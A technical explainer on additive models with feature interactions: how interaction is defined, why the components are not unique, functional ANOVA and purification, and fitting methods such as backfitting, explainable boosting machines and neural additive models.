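# Additive models with feature interactions, and how feature importance is read from them

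## What an additive model with interactions is

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions of its input features. To estimate a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, such a model might start from a constant, add a number that depends only on the patient's age, add another that depends only on blood pressure, and so on for the other features. Statisticians developed these models in the 1980s as a more flexible form of linear regression. In the basic version, each function uses a single feature. Since many outcomes depend on features jointly, later versions also add functions of two or more features to capture these interactions.

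### From weights to functions

A linear model gives each feature $x_j$ a weight $w_j$ and computes a score:

$$F(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The product $w_jx_j$ is the feature's contribution to the score for one input. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes reading a linear model's weights, which describe its general behaviour, from reading these products, which describe a single case. The drawback of a linear model is that ageing from 30 to 40 has to change the score by exactly as much as ageing from 70 to 80.

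An additive model drops that restriction. It replaces each product with a function of the same feature, and the function may bend:

$$F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Each $f_j$ is a component function (many papers say "shape function"), and a component function of a single feature is a main effect. The contribution of feature $j$ is now $f_j(x_j)$, so a plot of $f_j$ shows the contribution for every value the feature can take. By convention each function averages zero over the data, so the constant $b$ sets the overall level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents a pneumonia model built from the records of hospital patients. In that model, the contribution of age is about −0.25 below age 50 and rises to about 0.35 from age 85 on.

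The original reason for limiting each function to one feature was statistical. A simple way to estimate an unknown function at some point is to average the outcomes of nearby data points, but with many features hardly any points are nearby, so the average has to include distant ones. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, call this the chief motivation for the additive form, since estimating each function requires data points that are close in only one feature. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, had already proved that, under smoothness assumptions, estimates of the component functions converge at the same rate with many features as with one. If the true function is not additive, the estimates converge to the closest additive function, which may still differ considerably from the true one.

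Hastie and Tibshirani tried the method on 306 breast cancer patients, predicting five-year survival from age, year of operation and the number of affected lymph nodes. Fitting a straight line to each feature explained 7% of the deviance (a measure of misfit used here in place of variance), and fitting a smooth curve to each explained 13%. A formula that other statisticians had worked out by hand for the same data explained 15%. It included a product of age and year of operation, which no sum of single-feature functions can express.

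### The link function

Survival is a yes/no outcome, and a sum of functions can come out as any number at all, including numbers that make no sense as probabilities. The word "generalised" in generalised additive model (GAM) refers to the remedy. A link function $g$ connects the expected outcome to the score, so that $g(E[y]) = F(x)$. For yes/no outcomes the usual choice is the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = F(x)$$

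The probability $p$ then lies between 0 and 1, whatever the score. Hastie and Tibshirani add that a change in a population's background risk alters only the constant, which is useful in medicine.

Contributions add up in log-odds, not in probability, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. In a model with a constant of −3 and two risk factors that each contribute +1, a person with neither factor has a probability of 4.7%. One factor raises it to 11.9%, an increase of about 7 percentage points, and the second raises it to 26.9%, an increase of 15 points. For somebody whose other features had already put the score at 0, another +1 would raise the probability by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. In each case, the +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

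### What counts as an interaction

Two features interact in a function when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to work with: $F$ has no interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ if it equals the sum of two functions, one without $x_i$ and one without $x_j$. Features can appear in the same term of a formula without interacting. In an example from *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013), $F = \log(x_1^2x_3) + x_2x_3$, only $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact. The features $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not, because the logarithm splits into $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$.

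For two yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, four evaluations of the function settle the matter:

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

This is the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If $F$ is a sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, each of the values $g(1)$, $g(0)$, $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero. Any other features are held fixed when computing the difference, and "no interaction" means that it is zero at every setting of them. When features take more than two values, the difference must be zero for every choice of two values of each. For smooth functions, Friedman (2024) states in *Function Trees* that features $x_i$ and $x_j$ interact if the second derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ is nonzero anywhere that the data reach.

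The smallest example is a product of two yes/no risk factors,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2.$$

The score is 1 if both factors are present and 0 otherwise. The four-point test gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the factors interact. Main effects alone cannot reproduce this score, because any sum $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ that equals 0 in the other three cases must also equal 0 when both factors are present.

Real risk factors are rarely so clean, and with them the answer can depend on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, work through data on lung cancer risk:

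| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smoker | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

The test gives 0.0299 for these probabilities, or about three more cases per hundred people than the two separate effects would add up to. But the two exposures together multiply the odds by only 0.80 times what their separate effects predict, which makes the four-point difference in log-odds about −0.22. An additive model with the logistic link would therefore need a negative interaction term, even though the interaction in probabilities is positive. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors affect the outcome, an absence of interaction in risk differences guarantees an interaction in risk ratios, so saying that two factors interact tells the reader little without the scale, which for an additive model is the scale of the score.

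Interaction is also different from correlation, though people sometimes use the words interchangeably. Correlation describes which feature values tend to occur together in the data, while interaction describes how the effect of one feature on the function's output depends on the value of another. Sorokina and colleagues found a strong interaction between time and place in counts of wild birds. A fatal eye disease was spreading slowly outwards from the northeastern United States, so the effect of a given year on the birds depended on where they were counted.

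The definition carries over to larger groups of features. Three features have a three-way interaction if their joint effect cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of the three. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$ has all three pairwise interactions but no three-way interaction. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has one, because its four-point difference in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 when $x_3 = 1$ and 0 when $x_3 = 0$.

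### The general formula and the number of terms

To represent interactions, the model needs component functions of more than one feature. Write $S$ for a set of features and $x_S$ for their values. The general form is then

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{S} f_S(x_S),$$

where the sum runs over non-empty sets of at most $n$ features. The number of features in a component function is its order, and the order of the model is that of its largest component. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define a generalised additive model of order $n$ in this way. Order 1 is the classical GAM. Order 2 adds a function $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for some or all pairs, and much of the machine learning literature calls it GA²M, the name that Lou and colleagues gave it.

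Components with more than one feature are nearly as old as the additive model itself. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* already covers sums of functions of at most $d$ features each, where $d$ is the function's effective dimension. Hastie and Tibshirani suggested multiplying two features together and smoothing on the product. This is less general, because a function of $x_1x_2$ has the same value at (2, 6) and (3, 4). General functions of two features came with smoothing-spline ANOVA, which splits a function into main effects and interactions, as analysis of variance does, and fits each piece as a smooth curve or surface. Wahba's (2016) lecture notes list the central papers, including a 1993 paper with Chong Gu and a 1995 application to diabetic eye disease.

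What holds these models back is arithmetic. A model with 30 features, a modest number, has this many possible terms:

| Features in the term | Possible terms | Values to estimate per term, if each feature takes ten values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 435 | 100 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 |

Across all orders, there are more than a billion possible terms. Most models of order 2 therefore include only some of the possible pairs. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. With the main effects, it has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to review one by one.

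Researchers disagree about whether readers can understand the pair terms. Lou and colleagues argue that a pair function is still intelligible because it fits on a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution. *BAM* (2026) objects that each of these surfaces may have a complicated shape, which makes the whole model hard to grasp intuitively. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) likewise says that pairs improve accuracy but reduce interpretability. Much seems to depend on the number of pairs, since a reader can study ten heat maps in an afternoon but not 435. A function of three features does not fit on a single heat map.

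Leaving out higher-order interactions can also make a model misleading. One of Friedman's simulated functions contains the term $15(x_4 + 0.4)(x_5 - 0.6)(x_6 + 0.2)$, in which the joint effect of $x_4$ and $x_5$ changes sign as $x_6$ passes −0.2. A model of order 2 has only one heat map for $x_4$ and $x_5$, so the map is a compromise between the two patterns. It doesn't show that the effect reverses for part of the population.

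At the other extreme, when $n$ equals the number of features, any function fits the formula. A large neural network, for instance, can be the single component $f_S$ for the set of all features, with every other component set to zero. The result is an additive model by definition, but it is as opaque as the original network, so the additive form alone does not make a model interpretable. Having few terms of low order helps, though even order 1 is no guarantee. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) cites an argument by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton that a linear model with a great many features is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network.

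### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

When an additive model has few terms and each involves few features, the terms themselves explain its predictions. The contributions shown in their plots are the numbers the model adds up to make a prediction. The alternative is to train an opaque model and then apply a second procedure that assigns importance to its features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this alternative can do serious harm in medicine and criminal justice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. One concern is that the later explanation may not accurately reflect what the opaque model computes. The two approaches are not entirely separate, however, since Bordt and von Luxburg prove that some later explanations recover the components of an additive model exactly.

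In the 1990s, a research project found that neural networks predicted deaths from pneumonia better than logistic regression did. A rule-based system trained on one of the project's datasets had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they had no way of knowing what other patterns like it the networks had learned. In the additive model of Caruana and colleagues, asthma has its own plot, and an expert who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero or redraw it.

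The plot shows what the model does with asthma, but understanding why took knowledge of the hospitals. Any other term's plot likewise shows what the model does, and understanding why takes knowledge of where the data came from. Pairs add a mathematical complication, because different sets of component functions can then add up to exactly the same $F$ while giving the features different contributions.

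## Why one model can be written in many ways

There are several ways to write the product of the two yes/no risk factors, $F = x_1x_2$, as an additive model. The obvious one is a single interaction with no main effects. That is model A below, but models B and C give every person the same score:

| Model | $f_1(x_1)$ | $f_2(x_2)$ | $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$ | Contributions for a person with both factors |
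|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 if both are present, otherwise 0 | 0, 0 and 1 |
| B | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | −1 if at least one is present, otherwise 0 | 1, 1 and −1 |
| C | $-x_1$ | 0 | $x_1(1 + x_2)$ | −1, 0 and 2 |

Someone who saw only model A would conclude that each factor is harmless alone. Model B would suggest to them that each factor raises the score and that the two partly offset each other, and model C would suggest that the first factor is protective. All three models compute the same function, so no data could show that one is right and the others wrong. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) opens with four versions of this function and calls their interpretations contradictory.

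Adding 5 to $f_1$ and subtracting 5 from $f_2$ changes no prediction. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman, 2022) points out that the same is true of any constant. The usual convention that each function averages zero over the data removes this freedom. Interactions bring a much larger freedom, because a function of $x_1$ alone is also a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. One can therefore add any function $g(x_1)$ to the main effect and subtract it from the interaction without changing a prediction. For two yes/no features, the constant, the main effects and the interaction table hold 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, but the model has only four values to determine them, which leaves five numbers free.

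Numerical features behave the same way. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give this example:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$$

The main effect of $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right. The same function also equals $(x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1$, which has no main effects. Lengerich and colleagues trace this to the point from which each feature is measured. Replacing $x_1x_2$ by $(x_1 - \alpha)(x_2 - \beta)$ and adjusting the other terms to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, but it adds $\beta$ to the coefficient of $x_1$ and $\alpha$ to that of $x_2$. So in a model with a product of age and blood pressure, the main effect of blood pressure depends on whether the analyst counts age from birth or from 50.

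Even if every term is centred, the same model can be written in more than one way. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each averages zero. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ can also be written as $6x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 - 5)$. Every term averages zero in both forms, but the main effect of $x_1$ is six times as steep in the second.

### A condition that leaves one answer

The term $x_1(x_2 - 5)$ averages zero overall, but not for a given value of $x_1$. At $x_1 = 1$ it averages −5 over $x_2$, and at $x_1 = 2$ it averages −10. This leftover slope is a function of $x_1$ alone, so it could just as well sit in the main effect. Functional ANOVA rules out such leftovers. It requires every component function to average zero over each of its own features separately, whatever the values of the others:

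$$\mathbb{E}_{x_j}\left[f_S(x_S)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } j \text{ in } S$$

If a table holds the interaction of two features, every row and every column of it must average zero.

For independent features, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding worked out the resulting decomposition in 1948. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) states the modern theorem: every function has exactly one decomposition of this kind, apart from differences on inputs that have probability zero. The reason is short. Averaging $F$ over all features makes every term vanish except the constant, so $b$ must be the average score. Averaging over everything except $x_1$ leaves only $b + f_1(x_1)$, which fixes the main effect of $x_1$. The interaction is then whatever remains:

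$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = F(x_1,x_2) - \mathbb{E}[F \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid x_2] + \mathbb{E}[F]$$

For larger sets of features, the formula continues with alternating signs, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes. When the features are independent, the components are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the score.

### One function in two populations

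Suppose that a share $p_1$ of a population has the first risk factor and a share $p_2$ has the second, independently of each other. The average score is then $p_1p_2$. Among people with a given value of $x_1$ the average is $p_2x_1$, so the main effect is $p_2x_1 - p_1p_2$. The full decomposition is

$$x_1x_2 = p_1p_2 + p_2(x_1 - p_1) + p_1(x_2 - p_2) + (x_1 - p_1)(x_2 - p_2).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side makes every $p$ cancel. The individual terms, however, depend on how common the factors are:

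| Term | Both factors at 50% | Both factors at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Main effect of a factor, present | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Main effect of a factor, absent | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Interaction, both present | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Interaction, only one present | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Interaction, neither present | +0.25 | +0.81 |

A person with both factors has a score of 1 in either population. In the first, the two main effects and the interaction each contribute 0.25. In the second, 81% of people have both factors, so a score of 1 is common, and the same three terms contribute 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. For people in the second population with neither factor, the interaction is +0.81 because the other terms add up to −0.81 and their score is 0.

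A factor's main effect rises by 0.5 from absent to present in the first population and by 0.9 in the second. This rise is the average effect of acquiring the factor. Acquiring it makes a difference only for people who already have the other factor, so each factor's main effect depends on how common the other is. The four-point difference that defines an interaction is 1 in both columns because the main effects cancel out of it. Whether two features interact therefore depends only on the function, but the size of the interaction's contribution for a particular person also depends on the population.

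*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the decomposition depends on the chosen distribution, which matters when analysts compare groups. If two hospitals had these two populations and used this same score, decomposing the score separately for each hospital would make each factor look almost twice as harmful in the second. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns of this kind of error when researchers use functional ANOVA to explain why outcomes differ between two groups.

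### When the features depend on one another

Real features are rarely independent. In California, many combinations of latitude and longitude lie in the Pacific Ocean, and averaging a house-price model over all combinations would include its predictions for houses there. Keeping the formula above but taking each average only over cases that occur together with the given value avoids this, but it can produce an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) demonstrates the problem. Take $F = x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction in the sense of a joint effect, and let both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation 0.5. Since a high $x_1$ tends to come with a high $x_2$, the main effects come out as $1.5x_1$ and $1.5x_2$, and an "interaction" of $-0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ is needed to cancel the excess.

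Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use this version anyway. They call such a term a redundant interaction, as opposed to a synergistic one, because it reflects information that the features share. They prove that when features are correlated, some models built only from single-feature functions contain interactions in this sense.

The statistician Giles Hooker proposed a different generalisation in 2007, and most work on additive models follows it. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features, under the actual joint distribution of the data. For a pair of features in a table, this means each row and column must average zero when each cell is weighted by the number of people in it. The correlated example then keeps its plain form, with main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction. But Hooker's condition allows the two main effects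 to correlate, so the variances of the components no longer add up to the total.

The two risk factors show what dependence does. Let half of the population have each factor, as before, but let the factors tend to occur together: 40% of people have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have only the first and 10% only the second. Hooker's conditions then give these terms:

| Term | Independent factors | Factors that tend to occur together |
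|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Main effect, present or absent | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| Interaction, both or neither | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Interaction, only one | −0.25 | −0.40 |

The main effects are the same, but the interaction is now four times as large in the rare cells as in the common ones. For two yes/no features, the size of the interaction in a cell is always inversely proportional to the share of people in that cell. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, generalized this rule to give Hooker's decomposition in closed form for any number of categorical features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends this result to continuous features by dividing polynomials by the density of the data.

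A unique decomposition requires some variety in the data. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves existence and uniqueness under conditions on the joint distribution. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding’s decomposition* (2023) assumes only that no feature is a perfect function of others and that the remaining dependence is not degenerate. For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues assume that the density stays above some positive minimum throughout a box-shaped region, but the California coordinates violate this assumption.

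With categorical features, a model can be written in more than one way when some combinations never occur. If everybody has either both risk factors or neither, then $x_1x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every person, so crediting the score to one factor or the other is arbitrary. If nobody has both, main effects can reproduce any score over the three remaining groups, so an interaction term is unnecessary. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* handles such cases by adding terms in order of size and skipping any that the earlier ones already determine. In a dataset of mushrooms with 22 categorical features, only 8,124 of about $10^{14}$ possible combinations occur, and main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost exactly. The classifier may still have interactions that affect its output for combinations outside the dataset.

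### Purification

Hooker's definition identifies the right components but does not make them easy to compute. Lengerich and colleagues supplied a simple method for models built from decision trees. Trees split each feature into intervals and give a constant value within them, so every component function is a table of cell values. For a pair of features, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the average of each row of the interaction table, weighting every cell by its share of the data. Subtract this average from the row and add it to the main effect of the row's feature.
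2. Do the same with the columns and the other main effect.
3. Repeat both steps until all the averages are zero, or close enough.
4. Subtract each main effect's own average and add it to the constant.

The procedure adds to one table whatever it subtracts from another, so the predictions stay the same. The example below applies it to model A, with independent factors that each occur in half of the population. The rows of the interaction table correspond to the first factor and the columns to the second.

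| | Interaction: neither, only second, only first, both | $f_1$: absent, present | $f_2$: absent, present | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After the rows | 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After the columns | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| After centring | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the values that the formula gave for 50%. Models B and C start from different tables and end at the same one.

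One pass is enough here because the factors are independent. When they depend on each other, correcting the columns disturbs the rows, so the method repeats the two steps. Lengerich and colleagues report that in simulations with randomly weighted cells, the first iteration moved almost everything that had to move. They also give a proof that each iteration at least halves what remains, but this cannot hold for every distribution. With the 40/40/10/10 population above, each further pass leaves 36% of the remaining imbalance. If the two factors agreed in 95% of people, each pass would leave 81%, which is more than half, and the method would still converge but more slowly.

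A three-feature term is a block of cells, and averaging it over one feature gives a table for the other two. Purification moves these tables into the pair terms, then the row and column averages of the pair terms into the main effects, and finally the averages of the main effects into the constant. It has to start with the highest-order terms because each step adds to the lower-order ones. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to boosted trees and stops at three features, because the tables for four or more become too large to handle. With 30 intervals per feature, a three-feature block has 27,000 cells and a four-feature block has 810,000.

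The weights are a separate decision. Yang and colleagues describe the procedure with plain averages, which assume that the data are spread evenly over all cells, and use weighted averages otherwise. Lengerich and colleagues compare equal weights, weights based on each cell's observed share of the data, and a blend of the two. They think the correct weights come from the population's true distribution, which is seldom known.

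### What changed after purification

Lengerich and colleagues applied purification to models that others might have interpreted without it. The clearest example is a boosted-tree model of California house prices. In the raw interaction between latitude and longitude, the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, the ocean no longer stood out, and the map showed the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

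They also trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used in bail decisions to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Many main effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in the other additive models. After purification, boosted trees with pairs agreed much better with the other models. The strength of the effects still varied with the choice of weights, which is a problem for an audit meant to measure how much a score depends on a defendant's characteristics.

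How much purification changes a model also depends on how the model was trained. The pairwise models of Lou and colleagues fit main effects before interactions, which leaves less for purification to move. In one such model, which predicted deaths in intensive care, purification made no visible difference to the curve for age. But it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions, and around a value of 50 the purified curve depended on the weights. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the predictions, so this noise must already have been in the interactions.

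Unpurified terms can also mislead researchers who design experiments. An earlier study tested whether random forests (large collections of decision trees) can detect interactions between genetic variants. The outcome was $x_1x_2$ in its "interaction only" simulation and $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ in its "synergistic" one. After purification with even weights, the two outcomes have equally strong interactions, and both have main effects, which are three times as strong in the synergistic version. The "interaction only" simulation therefore does not isolate the interaction, as its name suggests it does. Lengerich and colleagues read the study's results as showing that random forests more readily find interactions between variables with strong main effects, whereas the results had seemed to show that the forests are poor at learning interactions.

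### Building the condition into training

Purification corrects a model's components after training. Alternatively, training can allow only components that already meet the condition. If the model includes all the lower-order terms of each interaction, it can still represent the same functions under this restriction, because each of them has a decomposition that meets the condition.

Lu and colleagues do this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Their orthogonal additive kernel, which builds on earlier work by Nicolas Durrande and others, keeps only functions with an average of zero. If $A$ is the average of a random function $f$ over the data distribution, the new kernel is

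$$\tilde{k}(x, x') = k(x, x') - \frac{\mathbb{E}[A f(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[A f(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}.$$

The subtracted part is what one could infer about the function from its average. The kernel for an interaction is the product of its features' kernels, so it averages to zero over each feature.

To test this, they generated noisy data from $x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2)$ and fitted the model nine times from different starting points. Without the constraint, the runs ended in three different solutions, and in the one they plot, the interaction term included part of the curve for $x_1$ and the slope for $x_2$. With the constraint, all nine runs reached the same solution and recovered the true components. The constraint also made models smaller. For a robot-arm dataset with eight features, an earlier unconstrained model had used an interaction of all eight. With the constraint, two main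 effects and one pairwise interaction explained over 99% of the model's variance. *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes* (2025) extends the kernel to simulations whose output is a whole curve, such as a quantity changing over time.

Neural networks need another way to meet the condition. Park and colleagues build each main effect from smooth steps, which take one value below a threshold and another above it. The model learns the position and steepness of each step, and a formula sets the second value so that the step averages zero over the data. Each interaction is a sum of products of these steps, with one step per feature in each product. Interactions therefore meet the condition automatically, and ordinary gradient descent can train the whole model.

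Park and colleagues then trained pairwise models on ten random samples of each of nine datasets and measured how much the component functions varied between samples. Their model varied less than two unconstrained neural models on all nine. On California house prices, its variation score was 0.035, against 0.071 and 0.075 for the other two, with similar prediction errors. Some of the variation comes from the samples, but removing the condition from their model made its components highly unstable, which suggests that the condition made the model more stable. In simulations where the true terms were known, they ranked terms by the size of their contributions. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing 0.5. The constrained model scored between 0.94 and 1, and the unconstrained ones between 0.31 and 0.52, so a term's size in an unconstrained model may be weak evidence that the effect is real.

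Newer methods combine the two approaches. Enouen and Liu train an additive model on inputs with some features hidden and switch off the terms that use those features, which pushes the components towards the version based on conditional averages. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a neural model that decides during training which features to combine. It leaves training unconstrained and applies the alternating formula afterwards. The formula can turn one three-feature term into seven terms and a constant, since every subset of the three features may receive a share. Applying it took a few seconds for 100 inputs.

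The constrained kernel, the neural steps and the formula in *SCAN* all average over each feature separately, as if the features were independent. For latitude and longitude, this again gives weight to points in the sea. The components are unique, but they differ from those Hooker's weights would give. A condition on the components also doesn't help when one feature can stand in for another. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that orthogonality constraints stop constants from moving between main effects, but models with quite different main effects can still predict about equally well when features are strongly dependent.

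## Fitting the terms and choosing the interactions

Training an additive model means estimating many functions from a single column of outcomes. When features are correlated, the best estimate of each function depends on the others. Splines, boosted trees, neural networks and Gaussian processes handle this differently. All of them can include interactions, so an analyst who wants a readable model must also choose which few of the possible pairs and triples of features to keep.

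### Splines and backfitting

A smoothing spline is a curve that balances closeness to the data against curvature. The classical way to fit one spline per feature is backfitting, which updates the functions in turn:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every function to zero.
2. Pick a feature and subtract the constant and all the other functions from the outcomes. This leaves the part that the rest of the model does not explain.
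3. Smooth what is left against the feature. The resulting curve, shifted to average zero, becomes the feature's new function.
4. Move on to the next feature, and keep going round until the curves stop changing.

Suppose that each of two risk factors adds exactly 1 to an outcome, in the population from the previous section where 40% of people have both factors, 40% have neither and 10% have each one alone. The outcome averages 1.8 among people with the first factor, because 80% of them also have the second, and 0.2 among people without it. The first update therefore credits the first factor with an effect of 1.6. Later updates correct this:

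| Update | Effect of the first factor | Effect of the second factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Both effects approach 1, and each round of two updates shrinks the error to 36% of what it was. Fitting each factor separately to the raw outcomes would instead give both an effect of 1.6. The model would then predict a difference of 3.2 between people with both factors and people with neither, when the real difference is 2.

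Di Cecco (2026) found this double counting in real data too, in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, which used a small neural network instead of a spline for each feature of the California house-price data. Training each network separately on the prices and combining them with linear weights gave a mean squared error of 0.499, with prices in units of $100,000. Backfitting the same kind of network for 40 rounds reduced the error to 0.380.

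For yes/no outcomes the algorithm needs an extra step, because the outcomes are not on the scale of the score. *Sparse Additive Models* (Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues, 2007) describes the standard solution. If the current model gives a case the score $F$ and the probability $p$, the algorithm replaces the outcome $y$ with $F + (y-p)/(p(1-p))$ and gives the case a weight of $p(1-p)$. It then backfits to these values, recomputes the probabilities and repeats.

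Backfitting also works for pairs of features, with a surface in place of a curve. Lou and colleagues prefer trees to splines for this, because they consider splines inefficient when the number of parameters grows exponentially with the order of the interaction.

### Boosted trees

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of Lou and colleagues' pairwise model in the open-source package InterpretML. Boosting builds a function out of many small decision trees, each of which corrects a little of the error that the earlier ones left. According to the package's documentation, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, training restricts each tree to one feature and cycles through the features in a fixed order. Combined with the details that Lou and colleagues give, the procedure is:

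1. Sort the values of each numerical feature into bins, up to 256 of them, with about the same number of cases in each.
2. Compute the current errors and fit a small tree to them that splits on the first feature only. Add a small fraction of its prediction to that feature's function.
3. Recompute the errors, do the same for the next feature, and cycle through all the features many times.
4. Freeze the main effects. Choose some pairs, and boost small two-feature trees on the errors that remain.

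An EBM also averages models trained on different random samples of the data, which makes the functions less noisy. Prediction then only requires looking up one value per function and adding them.

Because the steps are small, the order of the features hardly matters. In the example of the two risk factors, backfitting gives the first factor an effect of 1.6 and the second 0.64 after one round. Boosting with tiny steps raises both effects at nearly the same pace, so stopping early leaves both somewhat too small instead of favouring one.

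An ordinary tree picks its first split by how much that split alone reduces the error. This doesn't work for the pair trees, because once the main effects have converged, no split on a single feature reduces the error any further, so the first split would be random. Lou and colleagues therefore try every cut on one feature and, for each, find the best cut on the other feature separately on each side of that cut. They do the same with the features swapped and keep the better tree.

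### Neural additive models

A neural additive model (NAM) replaces each tree-built function with a small neural network that receives one feature. The model predicts the outcome by adding the networks' outputs and a constant. Gradient descent calculates how the prediction error changes with each weight, then moves all the networks' weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This fits the functions together instead of in turn, so each one adapts to the others throughout training.

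Backfitting failed in one of Di Cecco's experiments, where the model used one shared network for all the functions and obtained each function by setting the other features to their averages. The model improved for about 15 rounds and then diverged, with an error above 1,000 by round 40. Ordinary backfitting holds the other functions fixed while it updates one, but here each update changed the shared weights and therefore all the functions. Training the same model jointly gave an error of 0.376, slightly lower than a NAM's 0.388.

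Smooth networks fit sudden jumps poorly, so the original NAM uses special units. The larger difficulty is the number of networks. A model with 30 features needs 435 two-input networks to cover all pairs, and running them one after another is slow. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) combines them into one large network with no connections between the parts, so a graphics processor can compute them all at the same time. On a wine-quality dataset, this cut the training time with all pairs from 17.6 minutes to 0.7.

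Other designs reduce the number of pairs. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, add a layer whose weights select features during training, which makes two-input networks feasible when there are many features. GAMI-Net first trains the main effects, then trains a selection of pairs, and finally adjusts all the terms together. Enouen and Liu point out that adding triples to GAMI-Net would require at least a fourth stage.

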